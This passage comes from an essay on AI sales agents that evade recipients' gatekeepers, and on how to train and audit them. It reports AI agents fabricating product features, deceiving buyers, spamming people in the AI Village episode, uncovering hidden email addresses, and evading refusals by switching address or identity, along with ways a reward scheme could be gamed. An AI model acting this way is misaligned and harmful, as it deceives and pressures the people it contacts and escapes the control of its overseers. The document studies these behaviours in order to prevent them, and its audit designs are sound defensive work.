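Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could collect if the product was not as described. If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who lies earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per sale, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds 1/4. Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. But when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, the deposits made little difference. Deceptive sales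 averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without. Each condition had only five runs.

Telling sellers to be honest worked badly in another market. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that wrote competing product listings. The researchers showed each model some of a product's real features and counted how many of the features it added were false. Even when told to be honest, the models made up between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added. Of six versions of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist, only a warning about damage to the seller's reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with that warning, the two models made up 48 and 43 percent of the features they added, respectively, when told to win at all costs.

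When the prompt described how false claims would lose them sales, the models often reasoned about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. Actually losing sales had almost no effect on its own either. Fabrication fell to between 6 and 31 percent when the software followed each loss with a note telling the model to reconsider its recent changes. An agent in use may not connect a penalty with the conduct that caused it, whereas training makes that connection automatically because the score changes the model directly.

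Newer models can behave similarly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 agents sold expert services. When the same agents dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers focused mostly on price. Dishonesty became entrenched where sellers had no explicit concern for others.

A profit goal doesn't always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of coffee businesses, agents that maximised their net income showed no misconduct, and none messaged its direct rival. Much seems to depend on whether cheating is the easiest way to earn more in a given market. For the vendor's agent, that depends partly on how easily it can get past gatekeepers.

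### The AI Village emails

AI agents can make unwanted contact without a commercial motive. AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, gives agents computers and a shared goal and publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, its organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

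The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, mostly to thank software developers and educators, and checked that each one had gone out. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, found in the project's logs that one agent's notes recorded its Sent folder going from 58 to 59 emails after it wrote to the programmer Rob Pike. By Christmas Day one agent had counted 157 acts of kindness, though the account mentions only one confirmed positive response. Another had found a way to uncover email addresses hidden on people's profiles, which comes close to evading a gatekeeper.

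Pike was furious. The developer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop". The organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents stopped, but some had already begun preparing contributions to people's projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the organisers banned such contributions too.

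An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary, which carries a notice that it may contain inaccuracies, but it includes the organisers' original message. The organisers named the right measure in that message, and the agents still replaced it with one they could check. They had not learned to do this from being rewarded for emails during the project. The agents accepted the complaints, unlike an agent that evades a refusal. But they had treated days of silence as permission to continue, and they stopped emailing only after people objected.

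### Scoring what the agent does after a refusal

A vendor could count an accepted refusal as a finished task. If its agent earns $2 for accepting a refusal, while evading one is worth $1 on average, stopping becomes the better choice. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) hypothesizes that agents under pressure mistake their own justified refusals for failures, which fits this remedy. An explicit reward would train the agent to treat stopping as a possible success.

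Rewarding an agent for accepting refusals can teach it to seek them out. If a cold pitch earns 20 cents on average and accepting a refusal earns $2, the agent does best by writing to people who are sure to decline. The trainer can prevent this by starting each exercise just after a refusal, so that the reward depends only on what the agent does next. The agent might still learn to treat "not this month" as a final answer, because it is rewarded for accepting a refusal but not for asking what the assistant meant. Some exercises should therefore reward a follow-up.

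Agents can learn to stop without losing many sales. Manzoor and colleagues trained a model to decide when to quit a sales call, using past calls to work out when quitting would have been best. On calls it had not seen, the model cut total calling time by 54 percent and kept nearly all the sales. But it learned to abandon calls that were unlikely to succeed, which is different from respecting refusals. If customers who said no often changed their minds, the same method would train it to keep selling after a refusal.

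The vendor could also reward accurate records of who refused, when and in what words. A shared record would stop a second agent from approaching Ana as if nobody had asked her before. But an agent could record a refusal correctly and then evade it. AI Village's agents kept meticulous records and still showed poor judgement. An agent might also log a refusal as "no response", so the trainer has to compare the records with the original messages, kept in a log the agent can't edit.

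Honest records are harder to get if they lead to punishment. Suppose an evasion earns an agent $1, the penalty for a detected evasion is $15, and audits catch 10 percent of evasions. An agent that keeps quiet pays $1.50 on average, while one that confesses pays the full $15. To make confessing worthwhile, the charge for a confessed evasion must be less than $1.50, but it must also exceed $1, or the agent could profit by evading and confessing. If audits catch only 2 percent, keeping quiet costs 30 cents on average. No charge can then meet both conditions, so reducing the charge for confession can't make up for poor detection.

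### Learning from recipients and from comparisons

Clicks and replies are poor evidence that a message was welcome, since someone may open an email because its subject line deceived them or reply to demand that it stop. Surveys of recipients can also mislead, because the people who answer may not be typical and the vendor may prefer to survey its happiest customers. Ana can't rate a message her assistant blocked, but the vendor can use the assistant's refusal as a label from her side without asking her.

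Complaints are another source of labels, and Yang and colleagues designed a penalty around them:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share the platform forgives. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the penalty's overall severity. In the simulation, satisfied buyers complained by mistake about 5 percent of the time and τ was about 7.5 percent, so honest sellers received no penalty. They kept all their sales, compared with 91 percent under a strong penalty that forgave no complaints. The λr term increases the penalty for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less, so each lie draws fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess complaints was 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

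A seller could still lie as long as it kept complaints against it within the level that goes unpenalized. When Yang and colleagues told models to do this, the models misjudged the limit, lied too much and lost their reputations. An agent trained against the penalty for long enough might find the limit by trial and error.

Comparison data addresses the choice between appeal and evasion more directly. Human raters choose the better of two responses to the same refusal, such as an open request to reconsider and the same pitch sent from a new address, and the model learns to produce responses like the ones they chose. But the email from the new address may seem polite when read on its own, so raters need to see the whole history, including the earlier refusal, to know what is wrong with it.

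The pairs also need to distinguish evasion from rudeness. If every appeal in the data is courteous and every evasion is pushy, the model may learn only to be courteous. Some pairs should mark a blunt appeal as better than a charming evasion, and others should mark stopping as better than a second appeal. Even good data covers only the tactics its designers thought of, and later training on sales can weaken what the model learned. El and Zou started with a version of Llama that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and further training on customers' choices still made its pitches slightly less honest.

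### Written principles and hard limits

A developer can write down principles, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and train models to follow them. A vendor can add its own principles to the agent's instructions. The results from Yang and colleagues show that a general instruction to be honest may achieve little under competition. A model also may not act on a principle it understands. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios, and models often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards.

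These studies put the instructions in a prompt, so they don't show how well training on principles works. Specific rules may do better than general ones. AI Village's agents apparently obeyed the ban on unsolicited emails, which leaves much less to interpretation than "be honest" does, but this is one episode, and their goal gave them little reason to break the ban. For the vendor's agent, "do not contact anyone whose assistant has declined, except through an appeals channel" would be easier to follow and to check than "respect people's wishes".

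The vendor can also build limits into the software that sends the messages. Before each email or call, the software would check a list of people who have refused and block anything addressed to them, however persuasive the agent's reasons. It could still allow appeals through channels that recipients provide. Unlike a penalty, these limits don't depend on the agent having learned anything.

Such a limit covers only what the tool can detect. If the list contains only Ana's work address, a message to her private address will still go through. A cap on each agent's messages fails similarly if several agents write to her. *EAIR* (2026) tested AI agents that could each approve payments of up to $20, subject to a quarterly cap of $40. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those, several agents had each made payments they were individually allowed to make. The vendor's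 tool would need one list for all its agents, organised by person rather than address.

The agent must also have no other way to send messages. Willison first thought that AI Village should have disabled its agents' email accounts, but then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could register new ones elsewhere, so they needed an instruction as well. Training can make gaps in a limit more dangerous. If blocked attempts carry no penalty and the occasional message that gets through earns a sale, the agent learns where the gaps are. A blocked attempt should therefore lower the agent's score, unless it made an honest mistake about who someone was.

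### Agents that give up too easily

Suppose Ana asks the vendor for a price, and her mail server temporarily rejects the reply because of a fault in the vendor's authentication settings. An agent that has learned to avoid contact after a rejection may record the rejection as a refusal and stop. Ana then never gets the price, and she may conclude that the vendor ignored her.

Heavy penalties make an agent more likely to abandon legitimate retries. In the example of disguised evasion, deterrence required a penalty above $50. If the grader mistakes 3 percent of legitimate retries for evasion, a $50 penalty costs the agent $1.50 per legitimate retry on average, so the agent will abandon any worth less than that. An agent can also avoid penalties by contacting almost nobody, and a test that counts only evasions would give that useless agent a perfect score.

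Technical faults can also have the opposite effect. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), trip-planning agents followed fewer of their constraints when their tools malfunctioned or their tasks became longer. They were more likely to break a user's explicit requirements than common-sense rules. A sales agent whose emails keep bouncing might similarly look for another way to reach Ana and overlook an instruction not to.

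Training should therefore include faults and refusals that look alike but call for different responses. After a temporary delivery error, the agent should fix any problem on its own side and retry the same address under the same name, waiting longer each time. After a clear refusal, it should stop or appeal. Some cases will remain ambiguous. Branwen's great-aunt, for example, kept her voicemail full on purpose, though it looked like neglect. In such cases, the agent should not try new routes to the recipient but report the problem to the vendor, where a person may know of someone the recipient has chosen to take messages.

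## How to test whether an agent evades gatekeepers

A vendor that has trained its agent to stop after a refusal still has to check whether it does. An auditor can test this by setting up invented recipients, each with a gatekeeper, and recording everything the agent sends them. Sales figures won't reveal evasion, because a meeting the agent got by evading Ana's assistant looks the same as one it got honestly.

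### What to count

Evasion, as defined earlier, covers concealment, bypass and pressure. An auditor can't see these directly in a log, but can count the behavior that goes with them.

| Measure | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contact after refusal | Any further message about the same request within a set period, such as 60 days | Appeals, and replies to a recipient who writes first |
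| Change of channel or identity | A message from a new address, or through a new account, number or go-between, after a refusal | A route the recipient offers for appeals |
| Difference between versions | Content for the gatekeeper that differs in substance from what the person sees | A summary that matches the visible message |
| False statements | A claim to the gatekeeper that contradicts what the agent knew | Mistakes in the information the vendor supplied |
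| Appeals | An open request to reconsider | A repeated request with no new reason, which is contact after refusal |

The auditor should divide the number of contacts after refusal and the number of changes of channel by the number of recipients who refused. False statements and differences between versions can occur in the agent's first message, so the auditor should divide those counts by the number of recipients the agent contacted.

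If the agent writes to Ana again from a new address under a false name, that email counts under three measures. The headline figure should therefore be the share of recipients whose gatekeepers the agent tried to evade at least once. It should exclude appeals, because if they counted against the agent, a vendor could improve its score by training the agent never to appeal.

An agent's purpose is harder to measure. An agent with two addresses for Ana may routinely write to both, or it may try the second because her assistant refused at the first. A single message doesn't show which, so the auditor needs to know what the agent does when a message fails but nobody has refused the request.

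### Comparing a refusal with a fault

Suppose an auditor invents 400 pairs of operations managers. The two people in each pair have similar jobs, companies and needs. A coin toss decides whose assistant declines the agent's meeting request, and the other person's mail server returns a temporary delivery error. An agent that respects refusals should retry after the error, and stop or appeal after the refusal.

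The fault tests whether the agent follows up at all when it is free to continue. Each test recipient also needs a channel for appeals and a second address that the agent could find, since an agent with no opportunity to evade can't show restraint.

An agent might also stop because a refusal makes a sale unlikely. Manzoor and colleagues estimated that abandoning unpromising calls and spending the saved time on other customers would raise sales by up to 37 percent. To distinguish restraint from good time management, the test should include refusals from people who look like excellent prospects, such as those whose companies have publicly complained about their current software.

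Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for software permissions in *From Denial to Detour*. Without further prompting, all nine models they tested were 9 to 50 percentage points less likely to try another route after a denial than after a fault. When a failure had no stated reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault.

The following results for three sales agents are invented.

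| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retried after the fault | 368 of 400 (92%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| Evaded after the refusal | 12 of 400 (3%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 164 of 400 (41%) |
| Appealed after the refusal | 80 of 400 (20%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Retries minus evasions | 89 points | 13 points | 53 points |

Agent B evades the fewest refusals, but it also gives up after most faults. Dividing its evasion rate by its retry rate gives 13 percent, compared with 3 percent for agent A. If a developer made B as persistent as A and that ratio stayed the same, B would evade about 12 percent of refusals. Agent C continues much less often after a refusal than after a fault, so it clearly notices refusals, but it still evades two in five of them.

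### Varying the refusal, the target and the gatekeeper

An average over all refusals can hide the conditions in which an agent misbehaves. Suppose agent A's 400 refusals divide equally between clear and vague wording, and between an ordinary sales target and one the agent is about to miss. Its 12 evasions might fall like this:

| | Ordinary target | Target about to be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
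| Vague refusal | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

A vendor that sets hard targets, and whose prospects tend to decline politely, should expect something closer to 9 percent than 3.

Before the test, the auditor has to decide what each wording of the gatekeeper's refusal permits. "Ana is not taking meetings with new suppliers" is a clear no, while "not this month" allows a message next month. If a wording is ambiguous, the auditor could ask several people who don't know the results to read it, and keep it only if nearly all of them take it as a no.

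Agents may also differ in whether they accept a refusal from software. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents a search tool that could refuse when a question had no answer in its sources. Three agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer 24.4 percent of such questions with an ordinary tool and 83.7 percent when the tool refused. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent, although an instruction in their prompt raised it to 17.3 percent. These figures don't predict how the same models would treat Ana's assistant, because the tool refused for lack of an answer, not because a person wanted to be left alone. But they are a reason to test refusals from several kinds of gatekeeper, including an assistant with explicit instructions, a call screener and an employer's filter. An agent that defers to an assistant that explains its refusal might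 still ignore a screener that hangs up.

Two wordings, two targets and three gatekeepers make 12 combinations. Testing each combination with 100 refusals and 100 faults takes 1,200 refusals and 1,200 faults in total.

### How many refusals a test needs

If an agent evades a share p of refusals, the chance of seeing no evasions in n independent refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test finds no evasions, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance equal 0.05. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

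Finding no evasions in 300 refusals therefore puts an upper bound of about 1 percent on the evasion rate, and finding none in 3,000 lowers that bound to about 0.1 percent. An agent that passed the larger test could still evade up to 1,000 times in a million refusals. Agent A never evaded in 100 clear refusals with an ordinary target, but its true rate in such cases could still be almost 3 percent.

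Comparing two versions of an agent also takes a large sample. If an update cuts the evasion rate from 3 percent to 1 percent, the auditor needs roughly 770 refusals per version for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

These figures assume that each refusal is independent, but it is easier to run the same scenario many times than to write new ones. Suppose a test runs each of 30 scenarios ten times and finds a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 refusals are worth about 55 independent ones. If the agent never evades the gatekeeper, the upper bound on its evasion rate is then a little over 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Lian and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins of error.

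### *Toolflation*

The closest existing audit thoroughly covers just one of the measures, false statements. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) built markets in which AI sellers wrote descriptions of real software tools and AI buyers chose among them. The researchers took ten popular data-gathering tools from an online store for each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. They wrote 360 questions per platform, each asking for one fact about one product or account, such as its price or follower count.

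Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92 percent of the questions and four tools answered none. A buyer choosing at random would have succeeded 28 percent of the time, and one choosing perfectly would have succeeded 98 percent of the time.

The sellers ran on five models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each seller saw a real output record from its own tool, every current description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its one-sentence objective was to be selected more often in the next round. The prompt didn't mention honesty or suggest exaggeration. The buyers, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters, in random order. There were 20 markets, one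 for each combination of seller model, buyer and platform, and the sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times.

The researchers tested honesty by comparing the facts a seller promised in its description with the output record the seller had seen. They tested accuracy by comparing the same facts with what the tool returned in practice. An honest seller can fail the accuracy test if its sample record was unusually complete.

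The models promised more in their descriptions over time in all 20 markets, including facts that the tools failed to return for most products or accounts. But they differed greatly in how far they contradicted their own evidence. By the final round, Gemini's descriptions contained an average of 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8 on either.

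With Gemini as the seller, buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, barely better than chance, and on Instagram from 77 to 40 percent. The sellers had copied each other's wording until buyers couldn't tell the tools apart, and buyers mostly took the first tool in the list. With the other four models, buyers did about as well as before, and often better, because more detailed descriptions helped them choose among the capable tools.

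One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details that could answer none of the questions. Its Gemini seller began describing it as a product tool, and one buyer then chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and both times it lost all its customers until it resumed the false description. In the matching markets, the other four models ended up describing the tool's purpose accurately, and no buyer chose it.

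Tang and colleagues also changed the objective in shorter runs on Amazon. A one-sentence instruction to claim only what its tool returned cut Gemini's unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers succeeded 94 percent of the time. Telling Gemini that its revenue depended entirely on being selected raised unsupported claims to 5.4. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each altered objective had only one run per model, and instructions to be honest had much less effect in the market that Yang and colleagues studied. Still, an auditor should vary the pressure on an agent, because the two models responded so differently to it.

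Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged which facts each description promised. To check its judgments, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of 100 descriptions per platform. The two judges agreed on 97 percent of decisions for Amazon and 99 percent for Instagram. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for Amazon and 0.98 for Instagram. The same large gap between Gemini and the other sellers appeared with both judges. However, the count excludes vague promises such as "all fields", which Gemini's sellers often made on Instagram, so it may understate their exaggeration there.

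Tang and colleagues conclude that developers should test models as sellers before deploying them in that role. Their market doesn't test Ana's question, though, because buyers never tell a seller to stop contacting them. They just choose another tool, and a seller that improves its description after losing a sale is only competing. The sellers also had no second channel for reaching buyers and couldn't change identity. An auditor could give sellers both options, let some buyers' assistants refuse further messages from particular sellers, and keep the check against the information each seller had.

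### What related benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for sales agents mostly reward persistence. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, a benchmark in which half the score depends on how willing the simulated customer is to buy at the end. The other half covers selling skill, such as resolving objections and agreeing a next step. An agent that politely accepts an early refusal has little chance to earn points in either half.

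*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents selling smartphones to simulated buyers who resist. Some firm refusals end the conversation, so the benchmark can't show what an agent would do next. In one experiment, a manager with larger discounts took over if a buyer's interest stayed low, which reduced sales by 0.8 percentage points. Extending conversations from ten turns to 20 didn't help either. Agents made a sale in 44.4 percent of the shorter conversations and 42.6 percent of the longer ones. Persistence may be less profitable than vendors assume, at least with these simulated buyers.

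A sales benchmark can also miss a loss of restraint. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, ran both benchmarks on Javo, a sales agent from the company Tannenbaum founded. A version of Javo trained without examples of limits, such as not inventing discounts, scored 7.13 out of 10 on SalesLLM, against 7.01 for the full version. It also did slightly better on SmartSalesBench. These gains are small enough to be chance. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, however, it scored 58 percent, against 73 percent for the full version. The company would not have detected this drop from either sales benchmark.

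Other benchmarks test the assistant on the receiving side. In *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), a user's assistant arranges travel, insurance or a house purchase with an outside agent that may be malicious. The benchmark counts how often the assistant reveals private information or takes actions its user wouldn't want. Across seven models, mostly from 2025, the outside agent obtained private information in 37 to 88 percent of attempts and steered the assistant into unwanted actions in 2 to 60 percent. These results are useful for choosing a gatekeeper, but they don't measure whether a sender stops on its own, because the researchers told the outside agent to give up after a few turns of resistance.

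*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, which measures who is harmed when planted content manipulates a shopping agent. It records separately whether the manipulation succeeded and whether the agent still completed the user's task. Attacks on users succeeded in about half of the runs but left most of the tasks intact, so a user who checked only that the shopping was done would have missed most of them. An audit of sales agents likewise needs to record evasion separately from the outcome, because an agent can evade Ana's assistant and still get the vendor a meeting, even one that Ana finds useful.

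### Auditing agents in use

Once an agent is deployed, the vendor's sending logs are the most direct evidence of evasion. An auditor can compare every refusal with later messages to the same person, across all the vendor's agents and addresses. But the vendor controls the logs, and they may be incomplete. The auditor can check for gaps by adding test recipients to the vendor's contact lists. If those recipients receive 50 messages and only 45 appear in the logs, about a tenth of the traffic may be missing.

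Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, ran a large audit of this kind on 105 American websites that offer health insurance quotes and sell visitors' details to insurers and brokers. For each site, they invented a person with a separate email address and phone number. The phone numbers received fewer than 15 calls in total in the month before the researchers filled in the sites' forms, and thousands in the two months after.

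To test opt-outs, the researchers submitted the forms again for 105 new people, randomly divided into three groups. On the fourth day, one group opted out by phone and joined the national do-not-call register, another opted out by email, and the third did nothing. No method stopped the contact completely. The researchers judge phone opt-outs the most effective because calls to that group fell over time, but the group's average number of calls didn't differ significantly from that of the group that did nothing. Marketing emails also declined for people who never opted out, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have wrongly attributed that decline to opting out.

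The audit shows how hard it is to tell who ignored a refusal. Websites sell the same details repeatedly and often don't pass on opt-outs, so a call from a new number may come from a company that never heard of the refusal. The researchers didn't answer the calls, so they couldn't learn what each caller wanted or whether it was an AI. An auditor of Ana's vendor could give each vendor a different address for the same test recipient and have the recipient's assistant reply. A later message to one of those addresses would come from the vendor that was given it or from someone who got it through that vendor.

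Complaints can reveal tactics that an auditor hadn't thought of. Vekaria and colleagues collected 7,432 reviews and complaints about the companies behind the websites, and 176 people reported that callers got around their blocks by calling from new numbers. These figures don't show how common the tactic is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to write.

Complaints are also rare. In Tannenbaum's field trial of Javo, which covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, there were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 with no agent. A vendor would need more than 5,000 visitors to expect one complaint. Auditors read 5,000 conversations without knowing which seller was which, and found prohibited pressure tactics, such as false urgency, in 0.01 percent of Javo's messages and 0.05 percent of those from a general-purpose model. The trial had no independent statistical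 review, and it is weak evidence about cold outreach because its visitors had come to the websites themselves. Its rule for pausing an agent is still worth copying. The company would switch Javo off at any site where complaints exceeded three times their earlier level, without waiting for the trial to end.

If the agent deceives someone's assistant, that person may never find out, so complaints can supplement test recipients and logs but can't replace them.

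### What a test can miss

An agent may recognise an invented recipient and behave better than it would with a real one. A person with no history online, whose assistant refuses within a second in perfect prose, is easy to suspect. Auditors can give test recipients ordinary working lives and delayed, untidy replies, and mix them into real contact lists. They can also vary how realistic the recipients are. If the agent evades gatekeepers more often when the recipients are more convincing, tests with the least convincing ones understate evasion, and the true rate may be higher than any the auditors measured.

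Simulated people can distort results even when the agent doesn't suspect they are simulated. According to Tannenbaum, models' scores on the English part of SalesLLM with one customer simulator correlate at only 0.24 with their scores with another. A ranking of agents by how often they evade gatekeepers could be just as sensitive to which model plays the gatekeepers, so the auditor should use more than one model.

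AI judges also make mistakes. Gomaa and colleagues checked some of their judge's decisions by hand and found two errors in 40 on whether an outside agent had steered the assistant, and none in 80 on whether private information had leaked. When evasion is rare, even a lower error rate can make most flags false. Suppose an agent evades 0.1 percent of refusals and a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent cases. In 3,000 refusals, the judge would flag about 30 innocent cases and 3 real evasions. A person can read all 33, but finding the evasions the judge missed requires sampling the cases it passed. If the judge misses one evasion in five, finding none in 3,000 refusals puts the upper bound on the evasion rate at 0.125 percent instead of 0.1.

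Simple rules can replace the judge for some checks, such as whether the agent wrote again or used another address. Deciding whether a true statement was meant to mislead Ana's assistant still takes judgement.

Finally, the evasion may come from the vendor's software rather than the model. A test of the model alone could have missed the Chinese supplier's changes of phone number. Conversely, the sending software may block a model's attempt to write to someone who has refused.

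The auditor should therefore test the whole system as the vendor runs it, and keep separate records of what the model tried to do and what the system sent. If the system changes numbers without the model requesting it, the vendor has to fix its software. If the software blocks repeated attempts by the model, Ana is protected for now, but another vendor could use the same model without the block. If the records leave doubt, the auditor can rerun the test with a different model in the same system.
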